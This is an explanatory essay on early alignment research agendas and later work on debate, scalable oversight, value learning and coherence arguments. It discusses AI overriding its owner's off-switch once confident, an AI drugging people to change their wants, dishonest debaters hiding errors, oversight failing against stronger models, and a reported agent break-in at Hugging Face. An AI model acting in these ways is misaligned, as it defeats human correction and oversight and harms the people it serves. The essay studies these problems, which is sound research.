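But Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to be more capable than a person to imitate them perfectly, just as playing Go exactly like a particular master is harder than beating him. The developers would then need a dangerous AI before they could begin making a safe one. If the imitation were imperfect, they would have to know that its faults were harmless.

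Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He wanted a smarter overseer to look inside the weaker model and find out why it chose an action, which he called *informed oversight*. He also wanted methods for finding situations where a model would behave badly, or for proving that there were none. Both problems were unsolved, and he wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible to solve, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

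Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about efficiency than their argument might suggest. Yudkowsky recalled a version in which a million models checked one another's predictions, and estimated that catching the dishonest ones could take 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of work. Christiano believed that a fixed number of samples for each bad model might be enough, but he had already become pessimistic about using large groups of models in this way. Yudkowsky would have tolerated a twentyfold slowdown, more than Christiano would have.

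Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because few ideas directly addressed even one part of alignment.

### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

OpenAI's experiments on debate, in which people played both the debaters and the judge, revealed a more specific problem. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

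Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater can't say which without a calculation far beyond existing computers. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn to reject it. But they found that a debater could use a similar trick, in a form much harder to recognise, on every physics question they were studying.

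A debater can choose a sub-claim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assume the sub-claim and repeat the process. After many rounds, they have made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion, though each one looked reasonable at the time.

The judge can't simply demand that the honest debater find the error. A dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument has a mistake somewhere in its many steps. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If one of 625 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten has a 1.6% chance of finding it.

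Amplification has the same weakness. H may choose sub-questions that look sensible but that the model can't answer correctly. The final answer will then look just like one from a good set of sub-questions unless somebody examines the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano had hoped a model could guide people through arguments far too large to write out. They now thought people could rely only on arguments that were small compared with the computation used in training, or that would still hold despite a few mistakes. They believed many important decisions had no such argument to support them.

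Experts often know more than they can prove step by step. A doctor may recognise an illness from having seen hundreds of patients, but might need a very long argument to justify the diagnosis to someone with no medical training. A neural network that has learned from billions of examples could have far more knowledge of this kind.

Christiano described two limits in his reply to the newcomer under his preface. The size of the tree that people could trust seemed to depend on how capable the model was, and a model might know things that no process of breaking down questions would bring out. He had mentioned some of these problems before 2018, but hadn't known whether fixing them would take small adjustments or a different algorithm.

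The different algorithm was *imitative generalisation*, also known as "learning the prior". Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing in snow. A network trained on them may learn that snow means husky, and will then make mistakes in summer. With imitative generalisation, a computer searches for a set of notes that people could use to label the photographs. It prefers notes that people find believable in advance and that lead them to the right labels, which amounts to maximising

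log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where z is the notes, P(z) is how plausible people find them, and the second part measures how well people predict each label yᵢ from its photograph xᵢ with the notes in hand. "Huskies look rather like wolves" and "anything in snow is a husky" might fit the photographs equally well, but people would find the second much less plausible. People then use the winning notes on new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

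This lets people use patterns that only a machine could find in large amounts of data. But useful notes about a complicated subject might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification or debate to use them. Christiano saw the method as continuous with iterated amplification and subject to basically the same limit from HCH. He said the method clearly didn't handle every case, and he had begun to focus on the hardest ones. That work led to a December 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer.

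### Scalable oversight in 2025 and after

Researchers now usually discuss iterated amplification as one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't check unaided. No leading developer appears to have announced training a major model with Christiano's full procedure, but his basic idea, that AI should help people supervise AI, is much more common.

Google DeepMind included the idea in its plan for advanced AI in April 2025, in a report whose first author was Shah. The report calls it *amplified oversight*. The aim is for people to judge an AI's output about as well as they would if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it. Debate is a prominent part of the plan.

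Some readers thought this complicated a method that already had trouble. In a forum discussion of amplified oversight, one sceptic argued that training from human feedback doesn't work well even on tasks that people can judge, and expected each new model to be at most as well aligned as the model that helped to train it. On this view, errors accumulate with each step of the induction in Christiano's preface. A defender replied that it could go either way, and the argument was about as unsettled in 2018.

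Researchers have made more definite progress on obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why they can't simply avoid long arguments. A calculation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge, so a debate can explore only a few of its branches. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, and two colleagues published new rules called *prover-estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, and the prover can challenge those estimates.

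The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. If neither side knows which of a hundred steps is wrong, the estimator can express a little doubt about each one, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is bad. Irving and his colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. One condition is that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

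That excludes some of the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which a few flaws anywhere would ruin the whole argument. One researcher was very impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments were a problem for methods that break questions down. The researcher also wanted to see more experiments with real debates.

Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT tested something closer to Christiano's induction in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, also in 2025. They studied what happens when a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger model. They measured the models' abilities with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in eleven games.

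"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" had language models play four oversight games and estimated how often the weaker side would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, even with the best choice of intermediate steps. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a hidden flaw in code, and 9.4% for a simulated war game. The rates fell further as the gap grew. Games are a rough substitute for supervising real research, and the estimates depend on how the ratings translate into skill at each game. But Christiano's induction needs every step to succeed, and even in debate the estimated failure rate was almost half.

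## What does Value Learning conclude about learning human goals?

Shah concludes that a machine can't work out what people want just by watching them, because it would also have to know which of their actions are mistakes. He then questions whether a very capable AI needs a complete account of human values. He recommends looking at systems that learn something more limited and keep getting corrections from people.

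At the end of the sequence, he reconstructed the argument that made the problem seem unavoidable:

1. People can't exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are, because it would find any weakness first and fix it.
2. An agent that nobody can exploit must look as if it maximises expected utility.
3. Maximising even a slightly wrong utility function can be catastrophic.
4. Human values are complicated, so the right utility function is hard to find.

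If all four steps hold, the makers of a superintelligent AI can influence only its utility function, because mathematics fixes everything else about it.

### The easy version of the problem

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Researchers have used it to learn tasks such as driving from human experts. Ambitious value learning would apply the same idea to everything a person cares about.

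Christiano removed most of the practical obstacles to find out where the difficulty lies. In his "easy goal inference problem", the machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought the problem was wide open even in this form.

A machine could use the table to imitate the person perfectly, but it would also repeat their mistakes. If someone always loses at chess because they overlook knights, the copy will lose too. To play better on their behalf, the machine has to treat winning as their goal and overlooking knights as an error. That requires a model of human error, which determines which parts of human behaviour the machine keeps and which it discards.

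Researchers used simple models of human error. Many treated a person as rational with some random noise, so that better actions were more likely than worse ones. Christiano thought this worked in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, but probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company. He expected a full description of human error to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour.

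A developer also can't train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model can predict decisions accurately without separating the good part of a decision from the bad part. Christiano suspected that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone has in mind. He still considered goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety, because researchers could start building and testing useful systems right away.

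### One breakfast, three explanations

Armstrong argued that machine learning can't discover a person's errors and values together without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person with two unknowns. The reward, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, is the process that turns wants into actions, including every bias and blind spot. Together they produce the person's policy, π = p(R), which is all an observer sees.

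Suppose Ann can have tea or coffee at breakfast and always takes tea. At least three accounts fit her behaviour:

| Account of Ann | How she chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

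Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in the first row gives the middle row. The signs cancel, so Ann's behaviour is the same, but a machine that acted on this account would bring her the drink she likes least.

Watching Ann for another thousand mornings wouldn't help, since all three accounts predict tea every time. Offering her new choices wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. One is that doubling every reward doesn't change what a rational person would choose, but this does no harm. Observers can often resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

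The possible loss is large. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to Ann and the other −1, and the machine has no information about which is which. If it always brings tea, it may lose her 2 points every morning compared with the right choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses her 1 point on average, whichever drink she prefers. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

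Armstrong's earlier post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* has a stranger example, in which an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch coerces it, like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Armstrong gives the agent's whole program, but even that doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

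One reader objected that Armstrong had simplified the question until nobody could answer it. The reader argued that a biologist could check whether the switch made a living creature worse at surviving, which would suggest that the switch had damaged it. This test is sensible, but it works only if we assume that a creature that survives less well has moved further from what it really wants, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong says is missing.

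### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Ann would ever do is a million bits long. The indifferent account consists of that program, a short instruction to ignore the rewards, and a reward of zero for everything, so it might be only a few hundred bits longer. No account that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than a million bits, because running its planner on its reward produces her behaviour. The indifferent account is therefore close to the shortest possible. So is an account in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does, mistakes included. Any believable account also has an opposite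 that is only two minus signs longer.

A believable account is probably longer, because it also has to include how far each action falls short of what Ann wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to explain that difference and give the size of the effect for each person. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

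Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. The proof about short accounts also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct account of Ann is a single 0. Machine-learning researchers usually favour simple models through *regularisation*, a penalty for complexity during training. Shah thought the result suggested that regularisation wouldn't solve the problem, but noted that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every such technique. Armstrong and Mindermann had also found that the problem remains if they count a program's running time as well as its length, or if they limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

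In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader argued that common sense was enough to reject the anti-rational account, since that morning they had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves in the gut. Armstrong agreed that any particular account was easy to reject. But he said there were very many others, a lot of them simpler than the right one, and ruling them all out would take so much information that the programmer would in effect be writing the reward function by hand. The reader replied that a few constraints on a large set of examples might rule out many of them. Armstrong said he would need to see the constraints written out before he trusted them, and the two didn't settle the question.

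The theorem doesn't make the task hopeless. People judge what others want every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions* and hoped that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

Looking inside the person might also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with an excellent hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having decided from his confident play that he holds the winning pair. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell the cases apart, but would first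 have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

### What happens when the model of people is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers always assume something about how people choose. Steinhardt and Evans discuss what happens if the assumption is close but not correct, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*.

A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R), where R is its reward. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette on 90% of mornings. The odds are 9 to 1, so the model infers that the reward for smoking is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than for not smoking. It cannot represent a habit the person regrets. As the smoker keeps lighting up, the additional data strengthens this wrong conclusion.

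Steinhardt argues more generally that machine learning is good at predicting things people can check but much less reliable at inferring hidden causes. A model can predict what the smoker does each morning almost perfectly while getting the smoker's wishes backwards. Testing it on new mornings won't expose the error, and a more flexible model may fit the behaviour better but still be wrong about the wishes.

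Steinhardt and Evans also pointed out that people act on information the observer doesn't have, and that they make long-term plans. A student who studies every night for an exam may look like someone who enjoys studying. If the observer sees only a few evenings, enjoyment explains the behavior as well as the exam does.

Modelling a particular bias can help a program infer what a person wants. In 2015 Evans, Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described a person who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to another branch closer to the starting point. A program that allows for temptation can therefore infer that the person would rather have eaten at the café. But the researchers had to know about temptation and build it into the program.

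In 2019, Shah and three colleagues tried to avoid this step by having a neural network learn the planner from data, without specifying the person's biases in advance. The learned planner sometimes led to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the person did. However, the network could only approximate planning, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. They recommended an approach between learning everything and building in known human biases.

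Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, then both at Oxford, later made the worry about misspecification more precise by working out how far a person can depart from the standard models before a machine infers the wrong reward. A machine that assumes noisy rationality can misjudge how noisy the person is and still infer the right reward. But under all of the standard models, it can infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong discount rate (the rate at which future rewards lose value) or is wrong about how the person's environment works.

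In December 2024 Skalse and Abate studied people who discount *hyperbolically*, giving extra weight to the immediate future, as psychologists think most people do. Such a person might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about such a person's reward to identify the best policy for them. This result is weaker than Armstrong's, since some things about the reward can still be learned. But it is more troubling in practice, because it holds even when the machine already has the right kind of model of the person.

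### Must a capable AI have a goal?

*Coherence arguments* supply the second step of the argument that Shah reconstructed. The simplest concerns circular preferences. Suppose someone will pay a cent for each of three swaps: a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry. A trader can lead them through all three, leaving them with the original fruit and three cents less. To avoid such losses, an agent must be able to rank its options consistently. For choices that involve gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

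Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts the theorem but denies that it reveals anything about what an AI will do. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Define a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it does what its policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise:

U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and 0 if not

Here *h* is the history and *a* is the action. The robot scores the maximum at every step, so it is a perfect utility maximiser. The same is true of an agent that always chooses an action beginning with the letter A, or one with a randomly generated policy. If the robot could live longer by departing from its policy once, it might score more by doing so, but we can prevent this by setting the utility to zero at every step after the first departure.

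The construction works because the utility depends on the whole history of the world. Someone who loses three cents by trading fruit in a circle may like histories that contain circular trades. If they care only about the fruit and money they end up with, the trades are a loss. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about the state of the world at single moments. People also care about things that such snapshots can't capture, such as whether someone kept a promise.

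In a later comment he described the theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. With ten possible outcomes, there are 45 possible choices between two outcomes. If the choices are consistent, a ranking of the ten outcomes can replace the list of 45. If the agent also has to choose between gambles, there are infinitely many choices, but ten numbers are still enough to describe them all. Whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones do.

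A utility function can also be a poor way to predict what a machine will do. For example, if we model a calculator as having the goal of giving correct answers, we would predict that it still answers 8 to 5 + 3 after someone hits it with a hammer, even though the blow may have broken it.

Shah rejected the argument that intelligence by itself requires an advanced AI to pursue goals, but he took seriously the argument that people are likely to build AI systems that do, which he discussed in the next post. The difference matters for safety because developers could only try to choose a good goal if every capable AI had to have one for mathematical reasons. If goals instead come from how people build AI, developers could look for useful systems without them. Shah claimed "with almost the force of a theorem" that coherence arguments alone gave no useful information about whether an advanced AI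 would pursue goals, while acknowledging that other smart people disagreed.

### Replies to the coherence argument

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but argued, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, that when describing a system as a utility maximiser helps someone predict it, the system will also seem goal-directed. One can describe a twitching robot this way, but the description doesn't help predict the robot, because one has to know what it will do before writing down its utility function. Shah answered that he had considered this definition of goal-directedness in an earlier post and argued against it. Even if the definition is right, it only helps people recognise goal-directed systems and doesn't establish that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

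Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence could change an agent's behaviour over time. An agent with inconsistent preferences keeps losing some of what it cares about, so it has a reason to make those preferences consistent, which would make it pursue them more effectively. On this view, the theorem permits a twitching robot, but anything with even weak goals is still under pressure to become more goal-directed.

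Shah thought this worked if the agent already cared about fairly simple things, but then goal-directedness was an assumption of the argument, not its conclusion. Part of their disagreement was about the word "imply", which in everyday English can mean making something more likely. Shah meant strict logical proof. Grace suggested "entail" for his title, and the post is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, accepts his logical point that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence.

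The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection to the coherence argument. Writers on AI safety had often said that certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't act like a maximiser of expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another would serve it better. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent's preferences meet their conditions, and don't prove that an agent that breaks those conditions will lose anything.

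His main target was *completeness*, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose someone can't compare a museum job at $50,000 with a laboratory job, and still can't when the museum salary drops to $49,000. They might swap the $50,000 museum job for the laboratory job, then swap that for the museum job at $49,000, and end up strictly worse off. But they can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the last swap and keep the laboratory job, which prevents the exploitation even though their preferences are still incomplete.

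The rule requires the agent to remember past offers but not to know future ones. Other ways of avoiding bad trades require the agent to know what offers are coming, and one reader objected that real agents don't know this. Under *There are no coherence theorems*, a commenter called the title plainly wrong because the theorems Thornley discusses are real and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also wanted a much stronger case against completeness. Someone else pointed out that complete preferences over every possible trade might take an intelligent system too many resources to work out. Thornley's example disproves the general claim that incomplete preferences always make an agent worse off, but it doesn't settle whether trained AI systems will have such preferences.

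In 2026 Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah had criticised, replied that Shah had misunderstood the argument. He argued that almost any training process that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove it. Yudkowsky thought this was why OpenAI's agents had been able to break into the AI company Hugging Face that July, and that less coherent systems couldn't have done so.

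Defenders of Shah answered that this was a good argument but relied on an extra premise, that developers train AI to care about outcomes. One of them imagined a school class playing a pretend stock market. If the pupils only want the share prices to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666, they will pass up easy profits. Another participant replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded coherently. The defender agreed that markets work this way, but said the dispute was about whether advanced AI will care almost entirely about outcomes.

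After these exchanges, it remains true that coherence alone doesn't imply that an intelligent machine will have dangerous goals, and even a critical reviewer in LessWrong's 2018 Review accepted this. But developers now train agents with rewards for completing long tasks, which strengthens the case for expecting goal-directed AI in a way Shah always allowed for. When he wrote the sequence, he didn't expect deep reinforcement learning on its own to produce human-level AI. By the time of the 2018 Review, he thought it had more of a chance, and so considered goal-directed systems more likely, though he didn't think it was clear that the method would produce them.

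Researchers have also begun to measure coherence. In February 2025 Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted a single utility function better and showed fewer circular preferences. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes before they saw the choices, so this isn't the empty kind of coherence that Shah described.

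However, the models had to pick one outcome from each pair. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found soon afterwards that the preferences models express can change with small differences in how a question is presented, including whether a neutral answer is available. A consistent set of answers also doesn't mean a model will act to bring about the outcomes it chose. The results are some evidence that consistent preferences can emerge from training, as Grace and Yudkowsky would expect, but weak evidence about goals.

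### Learning less, and continuing to ask

If an AI doesn't need a complete utility function, its designers can try to teach it narrower goals. In a post that Shah included in the second half of the sequence, Christiano contrasted two ways an AI could learn what he wants. With ambitious value learning, the AI could keep pursuing his goals after his death, and might take steps he would never have thought of. With narrow value learning, it would learn, for example, that he is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

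An AI that learns narrow goals still faces Armstrong's problem, since it has to decide whether a person who asked for Tuesday misspoke. But its mistakes matter less, and the person can correct them. Simple models of human error also work best in limited tasks. The hope is that many such systems could help people make decisions and do research without any of them having to learn what people ultimately value.

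Another approach leaves the AI unsure of its reward, so that it has a reason to consult people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley studied this in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner always judges the plan correctly, the owner will stop the plan if it is bad. The average then rises to 6, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

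This reason for deferring weakens as the robot learns. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, and the robot has become 99% sure that its plan is good. By its own estimate, going ahead is now worth 9.8 and letting the owner decide is worth 8.9, so it will ignore the owner, even if its confidence comes from a faulty model of what the owner wants. Yudkowsky called this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

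Armstrong and Mindermann describe another danger, in which an uncertain AI changes what people want. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 10, but the AI could instead give them a drug that made them want something very easy to provide. The AI is 98% sure that satisfying these new wants would be worth nothing because they wouldn't count, but if they did count, it would be worth 1,000. The drug is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 on average, so the AI prefers it. They add that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

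Shah also considered having an AI follow human norms while it carries out a task. People with very different values can live together because they share rules about what not to do, such as taking someone else's property. An AI could learn those rules without knowing what anyone wants out of life. But human norms developed among people with roughly equal abilities, so there may be no norms against harmful acts that no human has ever been able to commit.

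Each of these proposals needs information from people after the AI starts work, and Shah came to think this was essential for good long-term results. He compared an AI without feedback to a car driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors. If its programmers could predict the weather, the road surface and every other vehicle exactly, they could plan every turn in advance. In reality, small errors would build up and the car would crash. With sensors, it can correct an error before it grows.

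Shah used "people" to mean anything known to share human values, which could include a sufficiently good imitation of a person. He noted that ambitious value learning doesn't clearly meet the requirement, because a machine might learn a utility function once and then maximise it forever. Impact measures don't meet it either, since they aim to prevent catastrophes, not to produce good outcomes. Feedback also lets developers make improvements by training the people who supervise an AI, much as employers train the operators of other complicated machines.

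But people also make mistakes when they give feedback, so the AI still needs a model of human error. Shah recommended asking what any alignment proposal assumes about how to interpret feedback. Because questions like this apply well beyond inferring values from behaviour, he called the sequence "somewhat misnamed" and hoped that researchers with other approaches would read it.

CHAI has continued to work on systems that learn while they help. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI has to learn it from what the person does. For years, researchers could solve such games only in very simple settings. In April 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley introduced AssistanceZero, which plays one in the block-building video game Minecraft. The person has in mind one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures. AssistanceZero predicts the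 person's goal and next actions, and searches ahead much as AlphaGo Zero does. It did better than imitation learning and standard reinforcement learning, and people needed significantly fewer actions to finish building with its help.

This is good evidence that an AI can help with a goal while still uncertain what the goal is, even when it can't consider every possibility in turn. It is less informative about Armstrong's problem, because the researchers knew what their players were trying to build and could check whether the assistant had guessed correctly. For human values in general, there is no known answer to check a guess against.

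## Where do the three disagree?

The three disagree mainly about method and about which work deserves researchers' time. They address different questions, so a reader can accept much of all three. But few people worked in the field in 2018, and a researcher who spends a year on one programme can't spend it on another.

| | Embedded Agency | Iterated Amplification | Value Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
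| What kind of AI? | Any agent that is part of its world and smaller than it | Very capable systems trained with scaled-up versions of known methods | First a superintelligent AI that maximises a utility function, then systems with narrower goals |
| Where should research start? | With whatever is confusing about agents | With a training method and the ways it could fail | With the belief that an AI needs the right utility function |
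| What counts as progress? | Enough understanding to make the problems look easier | A method that stays safe as systems improve, at little extra cost | Knowing what a machine must assume about people, and which goals it can do without |
| What do people do? | Build a successor that they have to trust | Supervise every round of training | Reveal their goals through their behaviour, and keep correcting the AI |

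The three sequences' questions overlap in places. In Christiano's sequence, a supervisor training a model slightly smarter than the current one faces the problem that Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. A model that learns from people's answers also learns their mistakes, which raises Armstrong's problem of telling people's mistakes from their wishes. The writers also used one another's work, and Shah's sequence includes two of Christiano's posts.

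### Science and engineering

In the comments on *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and other alignment work to engineering because of how researchers work in each. Most alignment researchers, he wrote, make a direct plan for what people need to do, then look for problems with it and try to fix them. He called this backward-chaining. His own group started from what it could already understand and kept adding to it, which he called forward-chaining. He admitted that these labels might sound reversed, since his group thought about superintelligent agents while the others thought about existing machine-learning systems.

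Garrabrant illustrated the difference with a puzzle he had once given to Evan Hubinger. Some simple robots each have a fixed number of internal states and can signal to robots nearby, and the task is to find a way for a fixed number of them to get through any maze. Hubinger proposed a solution, looked for a counterexample, changed the solution and tried again. Garrabrant's approach was to prove everything he could about the robots until one of his results was a solution. He didn't think the story quite captured how he worked, but he couldn't find a better one.

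Christiano worked more like Hubinger. Amplification was a plan, and when obfuscated arguments revealed a flaw in it, he looked for another algorithm. Researchers who work this way know what each result is for, but a plan for one kind of AI may be of little use if developers switch to another. Garrabrant thought his own work would remain more useful after such a change, which was part of why he expected it to help more if advanced AI was a long way off.

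Christiano focused on prosaic AI to prepare for the opposite case, in which a theory that takes decades would arrive too late. A field can prepare for both cases, but the two positions lead to different advice about what to work on. Developers have since kept scaling up neural networks and reinforcement learning, as Christiano assumed they might. This supports his choice of problem, but it isn't evidence that amplification solves it.

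### What "aligned" should mean

Early in his sequence, Christiano reprinted "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", a short post from April 2018. He wrote that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The post drew 84 comments, mostly because of that sentence.

Christiano's definition of alignment is about motives. He compared the AI to a human assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, and learning more about the employer's tastes would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. An aligned AI could even build an unaligned one by accident.

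Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for a neural network, and he thought it would be wrong to assume that a system aims at whatever its developers trained it for. He found "what H wants" even harder to define.

Shah liked the definition because it divided the problem differently from ambitious value learning, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it. Christiano's approach is first to make an AI that is trying to help, and then to make it competent. Shah thought the first step contained the most urgent difficulty, because a well-meaning AI will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. In ambitious value learning, developers have to get both the definition and the optimisation right. Shah was still releasing Value Learning, the sequence he compiled, when he argued for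 this framework from Iterated Amplification.

Wei Dai agreed that the division might be useful, but not that the urgent problems were all on the side of motives. He worried that an AI could sincerely try to help people and still corrupt their values. It might:

- give them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt
- offer them entertainment as hard to resist as social media, or harder
- persuade them of a philosophical argument that was wrong

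Other people's AI systems might also manipulate them. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI that failed to prevent any of this would merely be incompetent. Dai felt that using "aligned" this way implied agreement with Christiano's priorities.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would realise it should help people understand their values, and would avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it had done so. Dai agreed that it would probably realise this, but thought helping would be much harder. He also asked how an AI could recognise a high-impact action before it knew what mattered to people. Almost every action changes something permanently, so "irreversible" has to mean that people can't recover what they valued. Shah was less confident about protecting people from manipulation, which probably requires a very competent AI, but he considered that problem further away.

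Christiano partly conceded. He had written in the post that a broader definition would include many problems that were much less urgent, but he now said he shouldn't have used a definition to influence priorities. He didn't think alignment in his sense was obviously more important than the problems Dai had raised, but he still wanted a separate name for it so that people could discuss it and compare its importance with that of other problems.

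They also disagreed about who had used the word first. Dai said that MIRI had given it a broader meaning, and cited Arbital, a site of explanatory articles on alignment and other subjects. Christiano said he had adopted the word in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it as a replacement for "control", and had probably misunderstood what Bensinger meant. But he pointed out that an early MIRI document called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered basically his own definition. That phrase doesn't resolve the disagreement, because an AI can pursue a goal without reaching it, as Christiano would say, but someone still has to decide which goals are beneficial, and Dai didn't want that question neglected.

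A participant in *A note on terminology* recalled that after a long discussion of this kind, Christiano started calling his narrower idea *intent alignment*. Researchers who care about the result as well as the motive sometimes speak of *outcome alignment*. Both terms are still somewhat ambiguous. Suppose a smoker who wishes he could quit asks an AI to order cigarettes. The AI might try to order them or try to help him quit, and either attempt might succeed or fail. Someone who calls the AI aligned could mean any of these cases.

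### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

The sharpest argument about MIRI's approach took place outside the sequences. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to an essay that Richard Ngo published in September 2018, a month before the forum opened. The page's title includes "something like" because the participants couldn't agree on what the dispute was about.

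Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, so physicists can calculate it from two numbers. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a short formula that derives it from an animal's basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to be more like momentum, and so finds it natural to believe in a simple theory of intelligence or an ideal way of making decisions. Ngo doubted both, and said this was closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations.

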